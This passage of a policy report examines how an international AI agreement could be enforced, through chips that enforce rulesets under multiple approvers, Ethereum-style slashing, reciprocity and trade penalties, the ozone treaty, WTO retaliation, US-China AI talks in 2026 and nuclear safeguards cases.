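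The guarantee processor could just report what the chip had done, or it could also enforce a ruleset. For example, it could block any operation that would take a model past a compute cap, or halt training unless the developer ran a required safety test. Guarantee processors would exchange signed records, so the count of operations could carry over when a half-trained model moved from one data centre to another. A developer that split a run among three cloud providers, as in the earlier example, would still hit the cap.

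A ruleset would apply to every chip that carried it, including chips owned by a government that no longer wanted to follow it. Aarne and Petrie see this as the ruleset's main advantage over a treaty. A state could leave only by making or buying chips without the guarantee processor, which would take long enough for others to notice and respond.

Nobody can write good rules for AI once and for all, so the chips have to accept updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. Each update lasts for a limited time, perhaps three months, after which the chip locks unless its owner installs a new update. Without an expiry date, an owner could keep the old rules by never updating. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

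### Five approvers

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller countries. The current rules cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP and expire in three months. After a serious accident, four of the five want to lower the cap to 10^24, but India objects.

If all five must sign, India can block the lower cap alone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that unanimity lets the approver most willing to take risks set the limit for everyone. If there is also no way to extend the current rules, India can make every chip in the system lock by refusing to sign anything, and it can use that threat to demand concessions. India's own chips would lock too, so the threat is most believable from an approver that has few chips to lose or has found a way around the controls.

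Letting any three approvers extend the current rules removes most of that leverage, because three would now have to refuse together to shut the industry down. If one refuses, the other four can keep it running under the old cap, though they still cannot lower the cap.

Letting any single approver extend the rules would make hostage-taking almost impossible, but one approver could then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres while all five publicly signed the lower cap. The chips there would accept the extension because they would have no way to detect the newer rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

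In a cryptographic k-of-n scheme, any k of n parties can act. If such a scheme let any three of the five change the rules, India would lose its veto and the lower cap would pass. But three approvers could also sign a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China, which China could block if changes required unanimity.

| Who must sign a change | Who can extend current rules | Fewest who can block a change | Fewest who can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign | Can others single out an approver? |
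|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Nobody | 1 | 1 | No |
| All five | Any three | 1 | 3 | No |
| All five | Any one | 1 | 5 | No |
| Any three | The same three | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Countries without a signature have less protection. Even if all five signatories must agree to a rule, they could agree to one aimed at a sixth country. Giving smaller countries a joint signature protects them as a group, but the bloc could still accept a rule that harms one of its members.

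The choice between unanimity and majority voting matters most when an approver cheats. Suppose inspectors prove that one of the five governments trained a forbidden model on old chips that have no guarantee processor. The others could try to punish it by signing a rule that slows its newer, declared chips. If rules require unanimity, the guilty government can block this one by refusing to sign. Requiring only three of the five signatures removes that veto, but it also lets three governments slow the chips of an innocent one.

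Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, either openly or through extra votes. For example, the United States and China could have three votes each and the three other approvers one each, with seven of the nine votes needed for a change. Either country could then block any change, and together they would need only one partner to pass one. Five parties would vote, but only the two governments that hold vetoes in MIRI's draft agreement could block a change alone. The leading AI powers probably have a fairly good idea whether they would one day be the violator or the victim, so they have less reason to accept majority rule than a state that had no idea.

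### Limits on the approvers

A baseline ruleset would limit the damage any approver or majority could do. When its current rules expired, a chip would fall back on a permanent set of allowed uses instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation on a small enough cluster, plus specific jobs the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model while governments argued about training caps.

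With a generous baseline, a hostage-taker could stop frontier research but not the everyday use of AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some people might even welcome that power, since frontier research would then continue only with every major party's consent. The drawback is that the baseline would be permanent. Nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it, and a model that looked safe when the authorities approved it might later turn out to be dangerous.

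Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This protects owners from new restrictions, but the approvers would have to start with strict rules and loosen them as they learned more. Governments might accept strict rules after a frightening accident. Otherwise they would probably prefer to start with loose ones, and the ratchet would then prevent them from tightening the rules in response to new dangers.

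Petrie and colleagues also describe a way to do without approvers. An owner could lock its own chips into a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. Two rival states could each lock some of their chips, check the other's proof, and then lock more. Each would promise to renew its lock well before it expired, so a failure to renew would give the other side some warning. No outsider could change the rules, coerce an owner or single one out, but nobody could use the chips to punish a violator either. A state that discovered cheating would have to wait for its own lock to expire before it could respond in kind.

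### Automatic penalties on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows that cryptographic evidence can trigger a penalty without a court or a council. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, participants called validators deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and then sign votes on which transactions belong in the record. A validator that signs two conflicting votes could help create two incompatible versions of the record.

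Anyone who finds the two signed votes can submit them as evidence. The other validators' software checks the signatures, then "slashes" the offender by destroying part of its deposit and removing it from the network. A lone offender loses only a small part of its deposit. Participants in a coordinated attack lose far more, because the penalty grows with the share of all deposits that belong to validators slashed around the same time. If that share reaches one-third, they lose their entire deposits.

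Slashing works because the two conflicting signatures are themselves the offence, so nobody has to establish what the validator intended. Many of the validators slashed so far seem to have run the same key on two machines by accident. The system that checks the evidence also holds the deposit, and withdrawal takes long enough for evidence to arrive first. A validator that stops responding loses much less, since it may only have lost its internet connection. Enforcement still depends on people, because enough validators working together could keep evidence against themselves out of the record.

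Few AI violations produce a pair of contradictory signatures that proves the offence. An undeclared training run produces no such pair, and if an inspector signs a statement that the run happened, punishment depends on the inspector's judgment, which the automatic system was supposed to replace. The closest match is an approver that signs a new ruleset and secretly signs an extension of the old one. Those two signatures would be sufficient proof, but someone would have to get the secret one out of the data centre using it.

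The deposit is a further problem. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 billion by skipping a risk assessment. If detection were 95 per cent likely and the penalty automatic, a deposit of just over $2.1 billion would remove the expected profit. At a hidden site with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the deposit would have to be $10 billion. A large company could perhaps put up the smaller sum. A state seeking military dominance would be unlikely to deposit anything close to what it hoped to gain, and the bank or government holding the money might refuse to release it. Deposits would suit companies that make frequent signed declarations and can be penalised when those declarations contradict each other.

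### What does not exist yet

Nobody has shown that several governments can jointly control AI chips. Ansari found no prototype of a system that required several parties to sign before a training run could start, and in April 2026 he rated the idea speculative. Its designers would have to decide how to store the keys, which governments could sign, and what should happen if one of them didn't respond. Cryptographers have long known how to require three signatures out of five, but it is much harder to make millions of chips enforce that rule in buildings owned by the people it restricts.

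The hardware would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in December 2026, coverage would become wide between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI could shorten the design work considerably, but it would do less to speed up customers' replacement of expensive chips that still work. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with parts that already exist, such as the network cards that connect servers, together with seals and cameras. That could make useful checks possible sooner, but with weaker security.

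The 20 million existing frontier chips would not enforce such rules. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach even the higher proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. Better training methods will also let developers do more with the same chips, so these chips could become more dangerous over time. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register them and watch for stockpiles, but this would again require the inspections that self-enforcing chips were meant to reduce.

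Even a perfect guarantee processor could check only the computation. Petrie and colleagues note that if a model is searching for flaws in a bank's software, the chip cannot determine whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. A developer might also evade a limit on model size by training several smaller models on separate clusters and combining them later, though the result would probably be weaker than one large model. Chips can best enforce rules about quantities, such as operations, data and the number of connected chips, while police would still be needed to enforce a rule against helping terrorists.

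### When one side gets free

Any of these locks might fail against a government with enough time and skill, which could be worse than having no locks. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that finds a flaw affecting a very large number of chips. That state could ignore the cap immediately, while its rivals' chips still enforced it.

In the five-approver example, requiring unanimity would make this worse. The state that had escaped could refuse to sign any update that released the others. It could also refuse to extend the current rules, and if no smaller group could extend them, its rivals' chips would lock completely. If three of the five approvers were enough, the others could vote to free their own chips. That would restore the balance without punishing the violator, so Iklé's complaint about restorative measures would apply again.

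Under an agreement based only on verification, a state that detected cheating could respond with its own chips at once. Though they are two of the main advocates of the hardware, Aarne and Petrie conclude, partly from a simple model of two rivals, that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with rules built into the chips. They make an exception for violations that could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, where preventing the violation would matter more than the freedom to retaliate. In 2025 they did not think a violation could bring such an advantage within hours.

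Rules built into chips carry less risk in domestic regulation than between great powers, because a company that got around them would still face its own government's police.

### Keys fixed in silicon

Licences, rule updates and attestations all rely on signatures that outsiders cannot forge. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, so it would be an obvious choice for signing chip licences. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic found no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, and that researchers expect attacks to improve.

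Two days later, three US agencies warned that they had learned from AI companies of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not named the affected systems, so a chip designer cannot rule out having chosen one of them.

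A software update can change a website's encryption, but not a public key and signature-checking circuit built into a chip's permanent hardware. Designers make these permanent to stop the chip's owner from substituting its own key. But if someone later learns to forge that type of signature, the approvers can't safely repair the chip remotely, because it would also accept a forger's update.

A forger could keep its own chips running indefinitely if they relied on operating licences. If chips relied on rulesets, it could also write new rules for other people's chips, including a rule that stopped them all. Dividing control among five approvers would not help if they all used the same signature scheme, since a method that forged one signature would forge the other four. If each approver used a different scheme, a forger would have to break all five when approval had to be unanimous, or any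 three when three approvals were enough.

Petrie's off-switch design, for example, uses ECDSA, according to Ansari. ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and the design wires its public keys permanently into the chip. A large enough quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures, which is one reason governments want to replace the scheme. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that the wider federal deadline has moved from 2035 to 2030. On the development estimate above, a chip begun now would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If it relied on ECDSA alone, its signature scheme would be close to obsolete when it went on sale.

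Switching to ML-DSA would address the known quantum threat but would rely on the mathematics that Anthropic's results have weakened. A more cautious designer could require two signatures of unrelated types on every update, so that a forger would have to break both. One could use only hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints, so it would not depend on elliptic curves or lattices. The National Security Agency (NSA) already approves some signatures of this kind for firmware. They tend to be large, and some types limit how many times each key can be used, but that matters little for rule updates that approvers sign a few times a year.

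The NSA's December advisory emphasized the ability to replace cryptography as much as its strength. It told operators to identify equipment that they cannot patch, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. AI chips with permanent keys and only one way to check signatures would belong in that category. Manufacturers could include spare keys and a second way to check signatures, but someone would need the authority to activate them. Anyone with that authority could replace the approvers by replacing their keys, so it would need at least as much protection as the authority to change the rules.

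## The case for members punishing one another

Most treaties have neither a police force nor chips that lock themselves, so members enforce them by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. They can go back to doing what the treaty banned, or they can exclude the cheat from trade, technology or some other benefit. Neither response needs an army or, in many cases, a council's permission, which makes this the most promising kind of enforcement without a central authority. It has worked well where members lost little by excluding the cheat, and badly where they lost a lot.

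### What reciprocity needs

The American political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane set out the theory in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). States that expect to deal with one another for a long time can cooperate, because a state that cheats now will lose the benefits of cooperation later. Axelrod and Keohane call this the shadow of the future. It matters more when governments take a long view, when the stakes stay about the same over time, and when each side quickly gets reliable information about what the other is doing. Cryptographic checks could help a great deal in providing that information.

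Reciprocity also requires that members can identify a cheater, direct punishment at it, and gain enough from punishing to make it worthwhile. Axelrod and Keohane thought these conditions became harder to meet as the number of members grew. A chip register helps members identify the cheater. Directing the punishment is a problem if the only one available is to resume forbidden training, since that endangers the members who kept the rules as much as the one who broke them.

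### How slow detection can be

A simple repeated game shows how much the speed of detection matters. While everyone complies, each member receives a payoff R in every period. A member that cheats receives a higher payoff, T, until the others detect it. Then they abandon the agreement for good, and everyone receives a lower payoff, P. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. δ is lower if a government is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

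If detection takes k periods, the total values are:

- **Complying:** R/(1 − δ)
- **Cheating:** [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation to hold:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, cooperation holds with a detection lag of six periods but not seven. If a period is a month, inspectors have six months to detect a violation.

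Members have much less time to detect cheating if the gain from it is larger. With T = 9, cooperation survives a lag of only two periods. Cooperation also becomes fragile if governments think the race is nearly over. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.7, it survives a lag of one period, compared with 68 at δ = 0.99. A sensor that raises an alarm within seconds easily meets any of these limits, but a hidden data centre might run for months before anyone finds it.

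The threat of permanent collapse has a weakness, which is that it hurts the punishers too. Once the cheating has come to light, everyone would gain by forgiving it and going back to payoffs of 3 instead of 1. A cheat that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Members could more believably threaten to suspend cooperation for a while and then resume it. With the original numbers, the suspension has to last this long:

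| Periods before detection | Periods of suspension needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 21 |
| 7 | No length is enough |

Faster detection therefore does more than make cheating riskier. It lets members use punishments short enough that they might actually carry them out.

### Small penalties first

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had worked this way for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied farmers, herders and fishers who shared irrigation water, pasture and fishing grounds. In the arrangements that lasted, the users watched one another or employed guards who answered to them. They usually imposed graduated sanctions, Ostrom's term for penalties that start small for a first offence and rise for repeated or serious ones.

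She thought small penalties could work because most users were willing to obey a rule as long as they believed others were obeying it. Catching an offender reassured the rest. A heavy fine on a farmer who took extra water once, in a drought, might only have made an enemy of him.

In some Japanese villages, guards who patrolled the common forest could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules. The guards kept what they collected, which gave them a reason to do an unpopular job. For serious offences the village could confiscate tools and horses, and in the end it could ostracise or banish a family.

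Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared resources in 2010 and found that the evidence broadly supported Ostrom's principles. But each of her own cases involved 50 to 15,000 people in a single country, not nuclear-armed states. The users had mostly made the rules themselves, knew one another, and could not easily leave.

An AI agreement could copy the ladder of penalties. Members might respond to a late declaration by requiring extra inspections at the violator's expense. They could deny it new chips for six months after a second offence, and might expel it for a hidden training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. The state would lose some of the secrecy that cryptographic checks had preserved, and other members could impose this penalty without hurting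 their own trade.

### Outcasting

The legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system does not need police, because its members can deny a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. They are answering the long-standing objection that international law is not really law because it has no police. They call this form of enforcement outcasting and distinguish it from the violence on which modern states rely. In a summary of their argument, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), they add that it goes well beyond shaming or shunning.

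One example is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments. A court could declare a man an outlaw, and nobody was then allowed to feed or shelter him. Iceland is an awkward model for a nonviolent system, since anyone could also kill a full outlaw without penalty. Excommunication under Catholic canon law is a better model, as is the Universal Postal Convention, which lets members stop exchanging mail with a country that refuses to let other countries' mail pass through.

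Outcasting works only with benefits that members can withhold from one country at a time. They can withhold mail service, but not a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits a country even if it did nothing to reduce the risk. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to make access to something else, such as chips, cloud computing or their markets, depend on compliance.

### The ozone treaty

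The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how to make such a tie. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country gains from a healthy ozone layer even if it keeps making CFCs, so each country had a reason to leave the phase-out to others. The protocol therefore banned members from trading these chemicals with non-members, and later extended the ban to some products that contained them. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers each time another country joined.

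Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and UN-backed scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit for the high membership. But manufacturers had also found affordable substitutes, and rich members paid poorer ones billions of dollars to switch, so the ban's effect is hard to isolate. The members that imposed the ban also lost unusually little, because they were giving up trade in chemicals they had already decided to stop using.

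Members treated violators within the treaty more gently. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories that made them.

A later case looks more like an undeclared training run. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions soon fell sharply. No country imposed a trade ban. Air samples had revealed the violation without anyone's permission, though only after about six years. The culprits seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law to save money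 on insulating foam, so Beijing had little to lose by stopping them.

### Permission to retaliate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses outcasting against its own members. If a country loses a dispute and does not comply with the ruling, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The WTO limits the retaliation to the harm that the winner is still suffering. In Iklé's terms, the penalty is restorative, and it does not cover harm already done. The results have varied with the size of the winner:

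| Dispute | Winner | Retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel tariffs | EU and others | EU threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of goods | US lifted its tariffs in December 2003 |
| US cotton subsidies | Brazil | Brazil planned about $829 million in 2010 | US paid Brazil to hold off, and settled in 2014 |
| EU banana rules | Ecuador | WTO allowed $201.6 million a year | Ecuador never used it, and the EU settled in 2009 |
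| US limits on online gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | WTO allowed $21 million a year | Antigua never used it, and the US did not comply |

Any injured member is allowed to punish a violator, but only a few can do so without hurting themselves more than the violator. The EU could aim its tariffs at products from politically important American states, such as Florida's oranges. Even so, President George W. Bush kept his steel tariffs for about 20 months and faced no penalty for them. Ecuador bought so little from Europe that its tariffs would barely have affected the EU, while Ecuadorean firms would have had to pay more for European machinery.

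The right to retaliate also depends on a final ruling, which a country that loses a case can now prevent. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019 for lack of judges, so the losing country can stall the case by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute among themselves, but it does not bind the United States. An AI agreement that left punishment to its members but relied on a single tribunal to identify violations could fail in the same way.

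### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed applying exclusion to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small, uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. The tariff was meant to make countries join, so it would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product.

Nordhaus tested trade penalties in an economic model of 15 regions. Without a penalty, the regions formed no stable coalition that cut emissions much. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought nearly every region in. At $100 a tonne, many stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. An AI club would face the same limit. Small trade penalties might persuade a country to report its training runs, but probably not to stop them.

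The model has never had a real test. The Climate Club that the G7 countries launched in 2022 has no penalty tariff. The EU now charges importers for the carbon in goods such as steel, but the charge does not penalize countries for refusing to join a club. Nordhaus also wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, which large countries may not accept. Countries that want to block an agreement can use exclusion too. In October 2025, governments met at the International Maritime Organization to adopt a carbon charge for shipping. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

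### Who pays for punishment

Suppose a violation costs each of the other 29 members of a treaty $1 billion, and any one of them could end it by cutting off trade with the violator, at a cost to itself of $3 billion. Ending the violation would save the 29 members $29 billion in total, but the one that acted would lose $3 billion to save itself $1 billion, so each waits for another to act. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because members that already have a reason to leave compliance to others also have a reason to leave punishment to others.

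If one member stood to lose $10 billion, it would act alone and the rest would benefit without contributing. Enforcement therefore tends to fall back to the largest members.

People are often more willing to punish than this reasoning implies. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, students spent their own money to punish free riders they would never meet again, and contributions to the group rose. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis changed the rules to let punished players retaliate. They did so after about a quarter of punishments, people punished less often, and cooperation declined. States that are punished can usually retaliate too.

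Members could agree by treaty to share the cost of punishment. If all 29 victims split the $3 billion, each would pay about $103 million to save $1 billion. They might compensate the member whose exporters lost most, or let the punisher keep confiscated chips, as the Japanese guards kept the sake. Members could also make punishment compulsory and penalise those that refused, though someone would have to pay to impose that penalty too.

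Enforcement in large coalitions also tends to weaken over time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom's growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Members had an incentive to sell restricted machines because the seller kept all the profit but shared the harm with the other allies.

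### When the punisher is vulnerable too

When there are only two large powers, neither can leave punishment to someone else, and each suffers the full harm of letting the other cheat. But they can also do each other enormous damage, which affects the threats they make, as recent relations between the United States and China show.

In April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. A month later the two governments agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points. China also restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals needed for magnets, weapons and electronics. It dominates the processing of these metals. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that these controls frightened the American government into a truce over technology. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition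 Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting that truce.

China found a way to make the United States back down without using force, which neither the Security Council nor a threat of air strikes offers. China could threaten to use the same leverage if the United States broke an AI agreement. But that leverage also protected China from punishment for spying that the United States had already detected and attributed. Two countries that can each hurt the other may enforce an agreement, or they may excuse each other's violations.

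### A model of two rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie model the choice facing two such blocs in an appendix to their work on hardware guarantees. Each can keep an AI agreement or secretly defect. Once one side detects the other's defection, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The value of a continuing agreement is set at 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe that harms everyone are worth 0. The other quantities are:

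- **U(W):** the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- **P(doom):** the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- **P(W|D):** the chance that the first to defect wins, leaving catastrophe aside.

Defection is unattractive when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as P(W|D), a government's chance of winning if it cheats, is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, which is odds of about three to one. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the limit falls only slightly, to 0.70.

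The value of winning matters much more. If it is 2, the limit drops to 0.56. The table gives the limit for other values, along with the risk of catastrophe above which even a certain winner would not defect:

| U(W) | Limit on P(W\|D) at 10% risk | Limit on P(W\|D) at 30% risk | Risk that deters even a certain winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 67% |
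| 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 80% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − 1/U(W), which comes from setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print the cut-off as 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 4, then under their formula the agreement is unconditionally stable above a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the correct figure is 75 per cent. At a 30 per cent risk, a government with a 90 per cent chance of winning would value defection at 4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 2.52, compared with 1 for the agreement. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 result.

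In this model, better verification lowers P(W|D), since a defector caught early has little time to build a lead. Between equal rivals, however, even instant detection can't push it much below 0.5. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, an even race is worth more than the agreement once U(W) passes about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state which valued territory and resources in simple proportion to their amount would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for a state content with its present position. Better verification alone would not keep a government near the top of the range in the agreement. It would stay only if it thought that a race would probably end in disaster.

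They also acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. Giving defeat a value of 0.3 instead of 0, with their other assumptions unchanged, lowers the limit from 0.74 to 0.68.

The only punishment in the model is a return to the race, the restorative response that Iklé thought too weak. It deters leaders only to the extent that they fear the race. Trade penalties could add an economic cost that does not depend on how much they fear AI.

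### Throttling trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein propose using trade in this way. The article appeared on 6 October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade so that China joins a deal that restrains both countries.

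After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration was the rational American response. Their later proposal has the same aim but adds a threat.

In the two-bloc model, the terms of a deal matter as much as the threat. Suppose a deal that left China second was worth 0.5 to China, and China thought it had a 40 per cent chance of winning a race. With the other assumptions as before, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.54, so China would refuse the deal. If trade pressure cut its chance of winning to 35 per cent, racing would be worth 0.47 and China would accept. A fairer deal, worth 0.6, would also persuade China to accept, without a trade war. These figures are invented, but they suggest that pressure and concessions can substitute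 for each other when a country is close to indifferent between racing and accepting a deal.

The threat to throttle trade has two weaknesses. American companies and consumers would bear some of the cost, and the events of 2025 gave Beijing good reason to doubt that Washington would put up with that for long. Pressure may also harden China's distrust of arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning Soviet–American nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

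An agreement must also give countries a reason to stay after they join. Washington could lift the throttle once China signed and reimpose it after a violation, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban encouraged countries both to join and to remain. For the deal to be mutual, China would have to be free to restrict rare earths if the United States cheated. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a related case for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would rely on each side's confidence that the other is constrained rather than on trust.

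### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China had started talking about AI, but they had not agreed to any limit that either could enforce. An earlier understanding covered only nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use them.

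Talks resumed through trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue during economic negotiations in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list contains no training cap, inspections or penalties. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

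Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". A Russian-language report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump opposed worldwide AI rules.

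The most specific claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work. Human involvement would also be very hard to verify, since no current probe can show whether an officer considered a decision or simply pressed a button.

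The United States tightened its controls on chips and remote computing in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. It did so for competitive reasons, and there was no AI agreement for China to break. Restrictions already in force are a weaker threat unless Washington is willing to lift some in return for compliance. Bessent said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead, the position that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

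The leaders have at least begun to meet often enough for the prospect of future dealings to affect how they act now. They were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

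## How nuclear and chemical weapons violations were punished

The treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons have the longest record of what governments do after inspectors catch a state breaking the rules. By 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had found six states in breach of their inspection agreements. Only Iran faced new UN sanctions within two years. Iraq was already under sanctions, North Korea avoided them for thirteen years, and Syria avoided them altogether. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations, and nobody wanted to punish them.

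### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Its other members promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA account for all their nuclear material under rules known as safeguards. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offender to remedy the breach and reports it to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

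The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides non-compliance cases by majority vote, and no state has a veto. Abstentions don't count, so 17 of the 35 members were enough to find Syria in non-compliance in 2011. But *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015), a detailed study of these cases, reports that the Board prefers consensus to voting and gives the accused repeated chances to explain. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, and leave that judgment to governments. Findlay approves because this keeps the inspectors out of politics. It also means that even a damning report has no formal consequence until enough governments want one.

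The agency can do little by itself. The Board can suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment and nuclear material. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all member states can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These are mild forms of the outcasting that Hathaway and Shapiro describe, and a government secretly building a bomb can manage without the benefits it would lose. It can also retaliate by leaving the agency, which is why, according to Findlay, the Board has tended to send serious cases to the Security Council instead.

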